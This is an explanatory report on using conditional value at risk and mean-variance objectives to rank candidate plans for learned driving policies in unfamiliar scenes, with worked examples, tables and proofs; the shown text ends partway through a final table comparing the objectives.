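# Conditional value at risk and mean-variance objectives for driving policies in unfamiliar scenes

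## How a driving policy meets scenes it was not trained on

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) and mean-variance objectives are rules for ranking options with uncertain outcomes. CVaR averages only the worst outcomes. A mean-variance objective averages all the outcomes and subtracts a penalty for their spread. In automated driving, the options are plans, which are paths the car could take over the next few seconds. Both rules make the car less likely to choose a plan that looks good on average but might go badly wrong.

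A driving policy is the software that turns what a car senses into a plan, or directly into steering and braking. Engineers now mostly train these policies on recorded or simulated driving, which never covers every situation. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets in use. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) created this shift on purpose by training policies in one simulated town and testing them on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that had not appeared in training. Researchers call such scenes "out-of-distribution", and this report uses the plainer word "unfamiliar".

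### Learning from recorded drivers

The most common way to train a driving policy is imitation learning. An expert drives while the car records its sensor data and the expert's actions, and a neural network learns to predict the actions from the sensor data. This makes driving an ordinary prediction problem, but *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a flaw in the approach. Training minimises the error in states the expert visited, but in use the policy encounters states that result from its own actions.

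Suppose the car drifts 20 centimetres to the right. The human driver kept to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from that position, and the network's next prediction is likely to be a little worse than usual. That prediction may push the car further out, where the recordings contain even fewer views, an effect researchers call compounding error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad it can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the policy departs from the expert's action at any one step, measured in the expert's own states, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over a drive of $T$ steps, the total cost $J$ of the learned policy $\pi$ then satisfies

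$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be no more than about $T\epsilon$. With one mistake per thousand steps and a drive of 100 steps, that is 0.1, whereas the bound allows 10. Some problems do reach growth of this order, but it is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$ if the policy is accurate in the states it reaches by itself and the expert could get back to normal within a few steps of any mistake. Their remedy, DAgger, aims at the accuracy. The policy drives, the expert labels the states it got into with the right action, and the policy trains again on everything collected so far.

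Steering adds a difficulty because it is continuous, so no network matches it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some control problems, a smooth, deterministic imitator must do exponentially worse when deployed than on the expert's data, even though the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid this problem, and policies that commit to several actions at a time can also avoid it.

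*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving policies on 269 turns in photorealistic simulators. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the policy drives and its actions change what it sees next. The paper also measured whether one released model's plan, two seconds ahead, stayed within a one-metre corridor around the human path. Inside junctions, the plan left the corridor on 2–3% of frames when it started from the human driver's positions, and on 12% when it started from positions the model had driven itself into. This gap matters for interpreting benchmark scores. Four released models produced successful plans for 86–95% of turns when each plan started from a recorded frame, but they completed only 9–68% of the turns in closed loop, even though the closed-loop rule was more lenient.

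In the same experiments, though, the models mostly steered back after drifting on straight road, which is evidence against the simplest account of runaway error. They had little room to recover inside junctions. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry, toward the side on which a given model was weak, made that model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. So a car can end up in an unfamiliar scene because the road is new or because it has put itself in an odd position on an ordinary road.

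### Choosing a plan by its score

Many current systems do not predict a single action. They generate candidate plans, give each a number, and drive the plan with the highest one, a recipe that *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes to the strongest planners that learn to go from sensor data to a path. With $\tau$ for a plan, $o$ for what the sensors report and $s$ for the learned score, *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes the choice as

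$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau} \, s(\tau, o).$$

The score can measure closeness to human driving, predicted safety, obedience to traffic rules, or a mixture. *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018) scores a path by adding the logarithm of its probability density under a model of the expert to the logarithm of the likelihood that it meets the goal. A planner can choose from a fixed list of candidate paths, or it can start from an arbitrary path and adjust it in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score, as Filos and colleagues do.

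All of this relies on the score being right for the plans the search considers. A network learns its scores from data, and nothing constrains them outside that data. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) describes the same problem in a learned model that predicts how traffic will develop. The model's predictions are arbitrary outside its training data, and a policy trained against it learns to exploit those that are arbitrarily favourable. If the car could try the actions out, experience would correct the model, but a fixed set of recordings provides no such correction.

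Choosing the plan with the highest score leads to a larger error than the model's average error suggests. Suppose a hundred plans are equally good, and a model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The model is unbiased on any plan picked in advance, but it overrates the highest-scoring plan by about 2.5 on average, because that plan is the one with the largest positive error. With a thousand plans, it overrates the highest-scoring one by about 3.2. A wider search therefore finds better plans but also larger overestimates, and which effect is greater depends on how much the plans' true merits vary compared with the errors.

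*DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when driving planners have more candidate plans to choose from. It took the 64 best candidates from each of six planners, added 960 more, and graded the results with a simulator-based measure that runs from 0 to 100. The best available plan improved by 0.2 to 1.5 points, but the plan that a single learned scorer picked got worse by 1.5 to 1.9 points. These losses are modest, but they come from a standard test set that was not selected for unfamiliar scenes. The scorer's errors would probably be larger in unfamiliar scenes, though the experiment did not measure this.

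A more drastic case comes from outside driving. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) had a planner search for action sequences that would take a simulated agent through a door in a wall, using a learned model to score each sequence. After 11 rounds of search, the plan worked on 56% of the problems. After 30 rounds, it worked on only 39%, although its predicted score had kept rising. They attribute the drop to selection. A candidate survives either because it is good or because the model overrates it, and longer searches can collect more of the overrated ones. The effect is not universal, since in six of their thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

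### Not knowing the model, and not knowing the outcome

A cautious planner needs some measure of how far to trust a score, and two quite different things can make a score untrustworthy.

Model uncertainty, which papers call "epistemic", comes from a lack of data about which model is right. A policy that has never met a roundabout has this uncertainty at its first one, and training on recordings of roundabouts would remove it. Outcome uncertainty, which papers call "aleatoric", remains even when the model is right. For example, if a car is waiting at a junction without signalling, and half of the drivers who wait there turn left, more recordings would make the estimate of one-half more precise but would not show what this driver is about to do. The distinction matters for unfamiliar scenes because, as Kendall and Gal (2017) point out in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning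 for Computer Vision?*, model uncertainty can identify inputs that lie outside the training data, while outcome uncertainty alone cannot.

The law of total variance separates the two exactly. Let $R$ be the result of a plan and $\theta$ the model, and treat both as uncertain. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \theta)\big].$$

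The term with the variance on the outside measures how much the models' average predictions differ, which is model uncertainty. The other term is the variance of outcomes within each model, averaged over the models, which is outcome uncertainty. To prove the law, we write the difference between $R$ and its overall average as the difference between $R$ and its model's average plus the difference between that average and the overall one. We then square the sum and take the average. The cross term vanishes because, within any one model, the differences between $R$ and that model's average cancel out.

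Suppose two equally credible models evaluate a plan to turn across oncoming traffic. One predicts an average result of 8 with a variance of 1, and the other predicts an average of 4 with a variance of 9. Each average is 2 away from the overall mean of 6, so the model uncertainty is 2², or 4. The outcome uncertainty is the average of the two variances, or 5, and the total variance is 9.

A planner that reacts only to total uncertainty cannot distinguish a busy but well-understood junction from a quiet but wholly unknown one. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) separates the two kinds of uncertainty so that a designer can set the aversion to each kind of risk separately. CVaR and mean-variance objectives can act on either kind of uncertainty or on both, so interpreting any experiment with them requires knowing which they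 acted on.

### Several scores for one plan

No one can list every model that fits a set of recordings, so the usual substitute is an ensemble, which is several models trained separately for the same task. Filos and colleagues train each model on its own random resample of the recordings, from its own random starting weights. Where recordings are plentiful, training pushes the models towards similar scores. Elsewhere the scores depend largely on chance differences in training, so they tend to scatter. They may not, however, because models trained on the same recordings can share a mistake.

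Dropout can produce several scores from one network. Engineers often switch off a random selection of the network's internal units at each training step to reduce its reliance on any one unit. Kendall and Gal also do this after training, so each run on the same input uses a slightly different network and returns a slightly different answer. Under certain assumptions, the spread of these answers approximates model uncertainty. Henaff and colleagues apply this method to traffic prediction. Dropout avoids the need to train extra networks, but each additional score requires another run.

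Either way, the planner has a row of numbers for each plan and must compare the rows. The table shows three invented plans under four models.

| Plan | Scores under the four models | Average | Lowest | Average of the two lowest | Average minus 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 0 | **7.5** | 0 | 5 | 5.6 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 5 | 5.75 | **5** | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 4 | 7 | 4 | **6** | **6.7** |

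Model averaging selects the plan with the highest average score, which is plan A, even though A gets a disastrous score from one model in four. The worst-case objective uses only each plan's lowest score and selects the timid plan B. The last two columns show CVaR, computed here over the worst half of the models, and a mean-variance objective. Both select plan C, but the choice depends on their settings. For example, multiplying the variance by 0.5 instead of 0.1 makes B the top plan. Filos and colleagues tested the average and the minimum, along with the maximum as an optimistic baseline. They suggested CVaR and mean-variance as alternatives but did not test them.

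### Detecting, recovering and adapting

Filos and colleagues separately measure how well a car detects, recovers from and adapts to unfamiliar scenes. Detection means noticing that the scene is unfamiliar. They use the variance of a plan's score across the ensemble as the signal, and judge it by how well it correlates with the accidents and traffic violations that follow. Recovery means driving through the scene safely anyway, measured by the share of manoeuvres that succeed in new scenes where methods that ignore model uncertainty fail. Adaptation means learning from the scene, measured by how much the success rate rises with the number of demonstrations an expert supplies on the spot.

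Detecting an unfamiliar scene, recovering from it, and adapting to it are separate abilities, and success at one does not ensure success at the others. A detector can correctly flag a scene as unfamiliar while the car still needs a plan for the next half-second. A cautious choice of plan can also bring the car through a scene that was never flagged. CVaR and mean-variance objectives help with recovery, but they can only choose among the plans the search has produced, so they do not help if every plan is unsafe. For such cases, Filos and colleagues set a threshold on the variance. Above it, the system requests a plan from the expert, follows it, and updates the models with what the expert did.

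## Conditional value at risk as an average over the worst cases

Much of the mathematics of CVaR comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proposed using it to choose, among portfolios with an acceptable expected return, the one whose worst losses are smallest on average. The same rule can rank driving plans if losses are replaced with scores, where lower is worse.

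Let $R$ be the score of a plan, which varies from one case to another. The cases can be the models in an ensemble, or they can be possible futures of the traffic around the car. Value at risk (VaR) is the score that marks the upper edge of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, and CVaR is the average score over that worst fraction. If scores vary continuously, this means

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)\big].$$

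Suppose the worst 5% of a plan's outcomes range from −20 down to −90, with an average of −35. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the VaR is −20 and the CVaR is −35. If the outcomes near −90 fell to −900, the CVaR would drop but the VaR would still be −20, so a planner that maximised VaR would rate the plan no worse. Many papers, including Rockafellar and Uryasev's, label this setting 0.95 instead of 0.05 because they use the share of cases outside the tail.

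### Three plans under five models

An ensemble gives a short list of scores instead of a continuous range. The table shows three new plans under five equally weighted models.

| Plan | Scores under the five models | Average | Lowest | CVaR at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, −1, −1, −6 | **−2** | −6 | **−3.5** |
| B | −4, −4, −4, −4, −4 | −4 | **−4** | −4 |
| C | −4, −4, −4, −4, 0 | −3.2 | **−4** | −4 |

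Model averaging picks plan A. The worst-case objective rejects A because of its single −6 and ranks B and C equally. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the worst 40% of five models is two models, so CVaR averages each plan's two lowest scores. Plan A gets (−6 − 1)/2 = −3.5 and wins because its second-lowest score is far enough above −4 to offset the −6.

The conditional average in the formula above gives the wrong result for lists like these. For plan A, the upper edge of the worst 40% is −1, and all five scores are at or below −1, so the formula returns the plain average of −2. With a strict inequality, only the −6 would count. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) point out in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that the formula holds only if no single score has a positive probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended CVaR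 to distributions that don't meet this condition. In effect, their definition includes only enough of the probability at the edge to bring the tail's total to $\alpha$. For plan A, the tail then consists of the model that gave −6 and one of the four that gave −1.

At $\alpha = 1$ the worst fraction includes every case, so CVaR equals the average. With $K$ equally weighted models, each carries $1/K$ of the probability, so at any $\alpha$ of $1/K$ or less, the tail includes only the lowest-scoring model and CVaR equals the minimum. For five models, this threshold is 0.2. Rockafellar and Uryasev give 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 as the usual tail fractions in finance, and with five models all three give the worst-case objective. A planner would need more than 20 equally weighted models for CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ to differ from the minimum.

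Above 0.2, $\alpha$ sets the weights on the sorted scores. At $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, the lowest score has a weight of two-thirds and the next has one-third. Plan A's CVaR is then $-1 - 1/\alpha$, which rises above −4 when $\alpha$ exceeds $1/3$. Across all settings, this example therefore has only two outcomes, A above one-third and a tie between B and C below it, so a small ensemble gives the designer only coarse control over caution.

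The same ensemble can supply more cases if each model predicts a distribution of results instead of one number. Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, do this for a small off-road car that learns by trial and error to drive fast, pooling the models' distributions with equal weight. They prove that the CVaR of the pooled distribution is never higher than the average of the models' own CVaRs. Suppose one model predicts a certain 0 and another predicts a certain −10. Their CVaRs average −5, but at $\alpha = 0.5$ the pooled distribution has a CVaR of −10. Neither model predicts any spread, so the difference comes entirely from model uncertainty. CVaR on a pooled distribution therefore penalises disagreement between models as well as the outcome uncertainty within each model.

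When $\alpha$ is small, pooling the models' predictions can let a single badly trained model determine which plan the car drives. If one of five models predicts worse results than all the others, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the average of the worse half of that model's predictions, and the other four models have no influence on it.

### Searching for the plan with the highest CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result is a second formula for CVaR, which does not require the VaR in advance and also works on short lists. For scores it reads

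$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{c}\Big\{\, c - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(c - R)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The expression in braces starts from a threshold $c$ and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by $1/\alpha$. For plan A at $\alpha = 0.4$, it gives −5 at $c = -4$, then −4 at $c = -2$ and −3.5 at $c = -1$, and it is back to −5 at $c = 0$. The peak is −3.5, which is the CVaR from the table, and it occurs at the VaR of −1.

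Raising $c$ by a small step adds that step to the first term. It also adds the step to the shortfall of every case below $c$, so the second term, which is subtracted, grows by the step times the probability below $c$, divided by $\alpha$. The expression therefore rises while less than $\alpha$ of the probability lies below $c$ and falls once more than $\alpha$ does, so it peaks at the VaR. With continuous scores, the average shortfall there is $\alpha$ times the distance from the VaR down to the tail average. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives that distance, and subtracting it from the VaR gives the tail average, which is the CVaR.

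The formula makes finding a good plan easier because the planner can adjust the plan and $c$ together. Under the original definition, the planner must find the edge of the tail again after every change to the plan, because different cases can move into the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that maximising over both at once gives the same best plan as the original definition. They also show that the joint problem is concave if every case's score is a concave function of the plan and the set of allowed plans is convex. In a concave problem every local peak is the highest one, so a search that only moves uphill cannot get stuck on a lower one.

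Maximising CVaR becomes a linear program when the list of cases is finite and the scores are linear in the plan. Each case $k$ gets an extra variable $u_k$, which must be at least 0 and at least $c - R_k$, and the program maximises $c$ minus the average of the $u_k$ divided by $\alpha$. Even large programs of this kind are quick to solve. According to *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, a talk abstract from finance, a 700 MHz PC could optimise a portfolio of 1,000 instruments over 20,000 scenarios in under a minute. VaR is harder to optimise because it can have many local peaks as a function of the portfolio. Brown and colleagues note that choosing a policy by VaR is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on all such problems as they grow.

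Brown and colleagues apply the formula to a learner that watches demonstrations and is uncertain what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. They sample many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations, weight them equally, and look for the policy with the highest CVaR across them. The sampled reward functions serve the same purpose as the models in an ensemble. Because the problem has a finite number of states and a policy's total reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, a linear program finds the exact optimum.

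A driving planner loses most of this guarantee, because a score from a neural network need not be concave in the path. The formula is still useful to a planner that improves a path in small steps. The cases that score below $c$ determine the direction of each step, and the planner updates $c$ along with the path. A planner that picks from a fixed list of candidates does not need the formula, because it can sort each candidate's scores and average the lowest ones.

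### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a measure of risk should have in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, and call a measure "coherent" if it has all four. Rigter (2022) lists them for costs in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Here they are for scores, with $\rho$ as the risk measure.

| Property | Condition | Meaning for a plan |
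|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $R_1 \ge R_2$ in every case, then $\rho(R_1) \ge \rho(R_2)$ | A plan that scores at least as high as another under every model never ranks below it |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(R + m) = \rho(R) + m$ for any fixed $m$ | Two extra points under every model add exactly two points to the plan's value |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(bR) = b\,\rho(R)$ for any $b \ge 0$ | Measuring the score in different units does not change which plan wins |
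| Superadditivity (subadditivity, for costs) | $\rho(R_1 + R_2) \ge \rho(R_1) + \rho(R_2)$ | If the score is a sum of parts, the value of the whole is at least the sum of the values of the parts |

VaR lacks the last property. Suppose five models separately score two stretches of road in a plan. The first stretch gets −10 from one model and 0 from the other four, while the second gets −10 from a different model and 0 from the rest. At $\alpha = 0.3$, each stretch has a VaR of 0, because only a fifth of the models give it a low score. The whole plan gets −10 from two models out of five and has a VaR of −10. A planner that checked the VaR of each stretch separately would therefore detect no risk in either. CVaR gives about −6.7 for each stretch and −10 for the whole plan, which is better than the sum of about −13.3, as the property requires.

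Superadditivity is easy to confuse with the inequality for pooled models. Stachowicz and Levine write the pooled-model inequality as if it applied to weighted sums of scores, but it holds for mixtures, in which one model or the other is right. For weighted sums, the inequality is reversed.

Rigter notes that the mean-variance objective satisfies only translation invariance. A large enough variance penalty ranks plan C below plan B, although C is at least as good under every model. CVaR never reverses such a pair, but it can rate the two plans equally. It does so for B and C at every $\alpha$ up to 0.8, because C's advantage lies outside the tail. Rigter shows that several policies can share the highest possible CVaR and gives an algorithm that chooses the one with the best average. Brown and colleagues instead maximise a blend of the average and CVaR, which also ranks C above B. They argue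 that this blend guards against excessive caution, such as that of a car that never merges onto a busy highway.

### Which shifts CVaR covers

A third way to write CVaR, called its dual form, connects it to distribution shift. Let $p_k$ be the probability of case $k$ and $R_k$ the plan's score in that case. Now let $q_k$ be any other set of probabilities with $q_k \le p_k/\alpha$, so that no case becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. For any threshold $c$,

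$$\sum_k q_k R_k \;=\; c - \sum_k q_k (c - R_k) \;\ge\; c - \sum_k q_k (c - R_k)_+ \;\ge\; c - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_k p_k (c - R_k)_+ .$$

The first inequality holds because turning the negative terms into zeros can only make the subtracted sum larger, and the second follows from the limit on $q_k$. The expression on the right is the one from the optimisation formula, and its highest value over $c$ is the CVaR. So no permitted reweighting can bring the average score below the CVaR. One reweighting does reach it: start with the lowest score and give each case its largest permitted weight, $p_k/\alpha$, until the weights add up to 1. The result is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$. Therefore

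$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{q_k \le p_k/\alpha} \; \sum_k q_k R_k .$$

With five equally weighted models and $\alpha = 0.4$, no model's weight may exceed 0.5. For plan A, the lowest average puts 0.5 on the −6 and 0.5 on a −1, which gives −3.5 again. At $\alpha = 1$ the limit is 0.2, so every weight stays at 0.2 and the result is the ordinary average. At $\alpha = 0.2$ a single model may take all the weight, so the result is the minimum. The dual form also shows why CVaR is coherent. An average with fixed weights has all four properties, and taking the lowest of many such averages preserves them.

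Suppose the cases are recorded traffic situations, and a cyclist runs a red light in 1% of them but in 4% of situations in another city. If no other situation is more than four times as common there, and the plan's score in each situation is unchanged, its average score in the new city cannot be lower than its CVaR on the recordings at $\alpha = 0.25$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the guarantee covers situations that become up to 20 times as common. The guarantee is usually pessimistic because it is calculated as if the situations that become more common are the ones in which this plan does worst.

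The guarantee covers only cases that already have some probability. If the recordings and the simulator never include a flooded underpass, its probability is zero, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero. An ensemble has the same limit. Suppose all five models in an ensemble give −1 to a path across an unfamiliar roundabout, but the path would really earn −50. The average, the minimum and the CVaR at every $\alpha$ are then −1. CVaR protects a car in an unfamiliar scene only if at least one model gives the dangerous plan a low score.

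Some driving systems therefore handle unfamiliar conditions separately. In *EVORA*, Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023) use CVaR for outcome uncertainty in off-road driving, where the same kind of ground can be more or less slippery. For model uncertainty, they estimate how common terrain with similar features was in the training data. If it was too rare, the planner penalizes paths that cross it.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRCC-LPVMPC*, widen the set of cases instead. Their controller records the differences between a car's predicted and actual movement, then considers every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of those records. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Some of these distributions therefore include errors somewhat larger than any on record, which reweighting alone could not produce. The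 resulting safety constraints resemble CVaR constraints, but they offer little protection against an error far outside the recorded range, because any distribution that gives such an error much probability lies outside the set.

### The cost of sampling the tail

A planner can compute CVaR for an ensemble of five by sorting five scores, but if it considers the possible movements of other traffic, it has to sample them, and estimating CVaR takes many samples. In the optimisation formula, only samples that score below $c$ add to the shortfall, and at the best $c$ they make up about a fraction $\alpha$ of the total. With 200 sampled futures and $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimate depends on about ten of them. For normally distributed scores, estimating CVaR as precisely as the average takes about 6 times as many samples at $\alpha = 0.05$ and about 21 times as many at $\alpha = 0.01$.

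Rare crashes make the problem worse. Suppose a plan scores 0 in 99% of futures and crashes in the other 1%, scoring −100. At $\alpha = 0.05$ its true CVaR is −20. A planner that samples 100 futures and averages the five lowest scores gets 0 if it draws no crash, −20 if it draws one, and −40 if it draws two. The chance of drawing none is 37%. If the planner compares many such plans, each with its own samples, some will almost certainly appear risk-free, and it will choose one of those. Choosing the highest score leads to a larger overestimate with CVaR than with an average over all futures, because tail estimates are noisier.

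For each sample, the planner must also predict how a plan would turn out, usually for hundreds of candidate plans several times a second. Cai and colleagues call this method "computationally expensive" and avoid it by applying CVaR earlier in the calculation. They take the CVaR of traction, the fraction of the commanded speed that the vehicle achieves on the ground ahead, and simulate each path once with that pessimistic value. The resulting score equals the CVaR of the score if the score rises linearly with traction, but otherwise the two can differ.

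CVaR is easier to estimate if we assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that it then depends only on the average and the standard deviation. For scores, CVaR is the average minus 2.06 standard deviations at $\alpha = 0.05$, and minus 2.67 at $\alpha = 0.01$. Every sample contributes to the average and standard deviation, so the estimate is steadier. Stachowicz and Levine object that a normal distribution leaves out rare, severe failures, and the crash example supports their objection. The plan's average is −1 and its standard deviation is about 9.9, so the normal formula gives about −27.5 at $\alpha = 0.01$. The true CVaR is −100, because the worst 1% of futures are all crashes.

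## Mean-variance objectives as a penalty on spread

Mean-variance objectives also come from finance. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) traces them to the economists Harry Markowitz (1952) and James Tobin (1958), and *Relative Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2013) gives three versions of Markowitz's approach. An investor can minimise the variance of the return while requiring a certain average, maximise the average while limiting the variance, or maximise the average minus λ times the variance. The last version suits a driving planner because it gives each plan a single number. Some authors replace the variance with its square root, the standard deviation (SD), so the objective for a plan with score $R$ takes one of two forms:

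$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{SD}(R).$$

At λ = 0 both reduce to the plain average, and a larger λ makes the planner more cautious. The table applies them at λ = 1 to plans A, B and C, which five models scored in the previous section.

| Plan | Scores under the five models | Average | Variance | SD | Average − variance | Average − SD |
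|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, −1, −1, −6 | −2 | 4 | 2 | −6 | **−4** |
| B | −4, −4, −4, −4, −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | **−4** | **−4** |
| C | −4, −4, −4, −4, 0 | −3.2 | 2.56 | 1.6 | −5.76 | −4.8 |

### Units and the penalty weight

If scores are in points, the standard deviation is also in points, but the variance is in squared points. λ in the standard-deviation form is therefore a pure number, while λ in the variance form has the unit "per point" and depends on the scale of the scores. At λ = 0.4, the variance form gives plan A −3.6 and plan B −4, so A ranks higher. Multiplying every score by ten with the same λ gives A −180 and B −40, so B ranks higher. Dividing λ by ten restores the original ranking.

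Such rescaling happens easily. Filos and colleagues score a plan by the logarithm of its probability density under a model of the expert, which is a sum of one term per time step. An engineer who averaged the terms of a 40-step plan instead of adding them would divide every score by 40. The variance would fall by a factor of 1,600, and λ would have to be 40 times larger to give the same choices.

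The standard deviation and the variance are interchangeable if the planner limits the spread instead of penalising it. *Robust Asset Allocation for Robo-Advisors* (2019) notes that replacing the standard deviation with a scaled variance leaves the solution unchanged, since limiting the standard deviation to 2 allows the same portfolios as limiting the variance to 4. As penalties, they behave differently when the spread grows. If the models' scores for every plan scatter ten times as widely around the same averages in an unfamiliar scene, the standard-deviation penalty grows tenfold and the variance penalty a hundredfold. With the variance penalty, the planner then comes close to choosing whichever plan the models disagree about least, however poor its average score.

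In any single scene, the standard-deviation and variance forms can be weighted to give the same plan. If a plan with nonzero standard deviation σ is optimal under the standard-deviation form with weight λ, it is also optimal under the variance form with weight λ/(2σ). But σ changes from scene to scene, so no fixed pair of weights makes the two forms give the same plan in every scene.

One argument for the variance form is that variances of independent quantities add. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* derives the form from three properties, including this additivity and a dislike of spread. If the scores of two stretches of road varied independently, the penalty for the whole plan would be the sum of the penalties for the stretches. Scores from an ensemble usually aren't independent, because the same models score both stretches and a model that gives one a low score may do the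 same for the other. If the two scores always rise and fall together by the same amount, the variance of their total is four times that of one stretch, while the standard deviation doubles.

### When a better score lowers a plan's rank

At λ = 1, the variance form violates monotonicity because it ranks plan B above plan C, even though C scores at least as high as B under every model.

To see how it happens, we can start from plan B and raise its fifth score by $d$ points. The average rises by $0.2d$, while the variance rises from 0 to $0.16d^2$. For half a point, the objective gains 0.1 and loses 0.04, so the improvement counts in the plan's favour. For four points, which turns B into C, it gains 0.8 and loses 2.56. More generally, if case $k$ has probability $p_k$ and score $R_k$, a small increase in that score changes the variance form at the rate

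$$p_k\big(1 - 2\lambda\,(R_k - \mathbb{E}[R])\big).$$

This rate is negative for any score more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the plan's average. At λ = 1, raising a score that is already more than half a point above average therefore lowers the objective. In the standard-deviation form, the threshold is $\mathrm{SD}(R)/\lambda$ above the average. Plan C's fifth score is two standard deviations above its average, so C falls below B in that form whenever λ exceeds 0.5.

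CVaR avoids this problem because it is a weighted average of the sorted scores with no negative weights, so raising a score never lowers CVaR.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give an example with two robot controllers and four equally likely disturbances. Converted to scores, the first controller gets −1, −2, −3 and −4, and the second gets −2, −2, −3 and −4. The variance form at λ = 1 gives the first −3.75 and the second about −3.44, so the robot would use the second controller even though it is worse. They conclude that robots should not use mean-variance objectives, which they describe as very popular in robotics. They are wrong to list translation invariance among the properties the objective lacks, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the variance. The standard-deviation form lacks only monotonicity among the four properties required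 for coherence.

Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, repair this flaw by letting an investor give away part of the gains before the mean-variance value is computed, and counting the highest value the investor can reach. For a driving plan, this means lowering some of the scores if that raises the plan's value. At λ = 1, the best change to plan C is to lower its fifth score from 0 to −3.375, which raises its value from −5.76 to about −3.94. Plan A rises from −6 to −5 and plan B stays at −4, so the repaired objective picks C. According to *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024), the repaired objective can still rate a better option no higher than a worse one. For example, if plan C's fifth score rose from 0 to 10, its repaired value would stay at about −3.94.

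How much the failure matters in an unfamiliar scene depends on how far the planner can trust its models. If one of the five models must be right, C cannot be worse than B. But if all five could be wrong, the fifth model's high score may be a sign that the models are unreliable in this scene, and the true score of C could be well below −4. Filos and colleagues suggest the mean-variance objective for a related reason. It directly reduces the variance across models, which they use to detect unfamiliar scenes. On this view, the penalty on C is a reasonable precaution, provided that disagreement between models indicates unfamiliarity.

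### When the penalty agrees with CVaR

For normally distributed scores, we can derive the multiple of the standard deviation that separates CVaR from the average. Let $\varphi$ be the density of the standard normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ the point with probability α below it. The derivative of $\varphi(x)$ is $-x\,\varphi(x)$, so the integral of $x\,\varphi(x)$ up to $z_\alpha$ is $-\varphi(z_\alpha)$. Dividing by the tail's probability gives the tail average, and for a general normal distribution

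$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{SD}(R).$$

The multiplier is about 1.40 at α = 0.2 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. A planner that uses the standard-deviation form with λ = 1.40 therefore ranks plans with normally distributed scores exactly as CVaR does at α = 0.2. The variance form has no fixed equivalent because its penalty grows with the square of the spread. At λ = 1.40, its penalty is half of CVaR's for a plan with a standard deviation of 0.5 and three times CVaR's for a plan with a standard deviation of 3.

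The scores of a small ensemble are rarely close to normally distributed. At α = 0.4 the multiplier is about 0.97, which gives plan C a value of about −4.75, but its true CVaR is −4 and none of the five models scored it lower than that.

The objectives differ much more when a plan has rare crashes. The earlier plan scores 0 in 99% of futures and −100 in the other 1%. Its mirror image scores −2 in 99% of futures and 98 in the other 1%, perhaps because a slow road is occasionally empty. Both plans average −1 and have a variance of 99, so both forms of the mean-variance objective rate them equally at every λ. The table compares their CVaRs with the value from the normal formula.

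| Tail fraction α | CVaR of the plan that may crash | CVaR of its mirror image | Normal formula, for either plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −5 | −2 | −14.9 |
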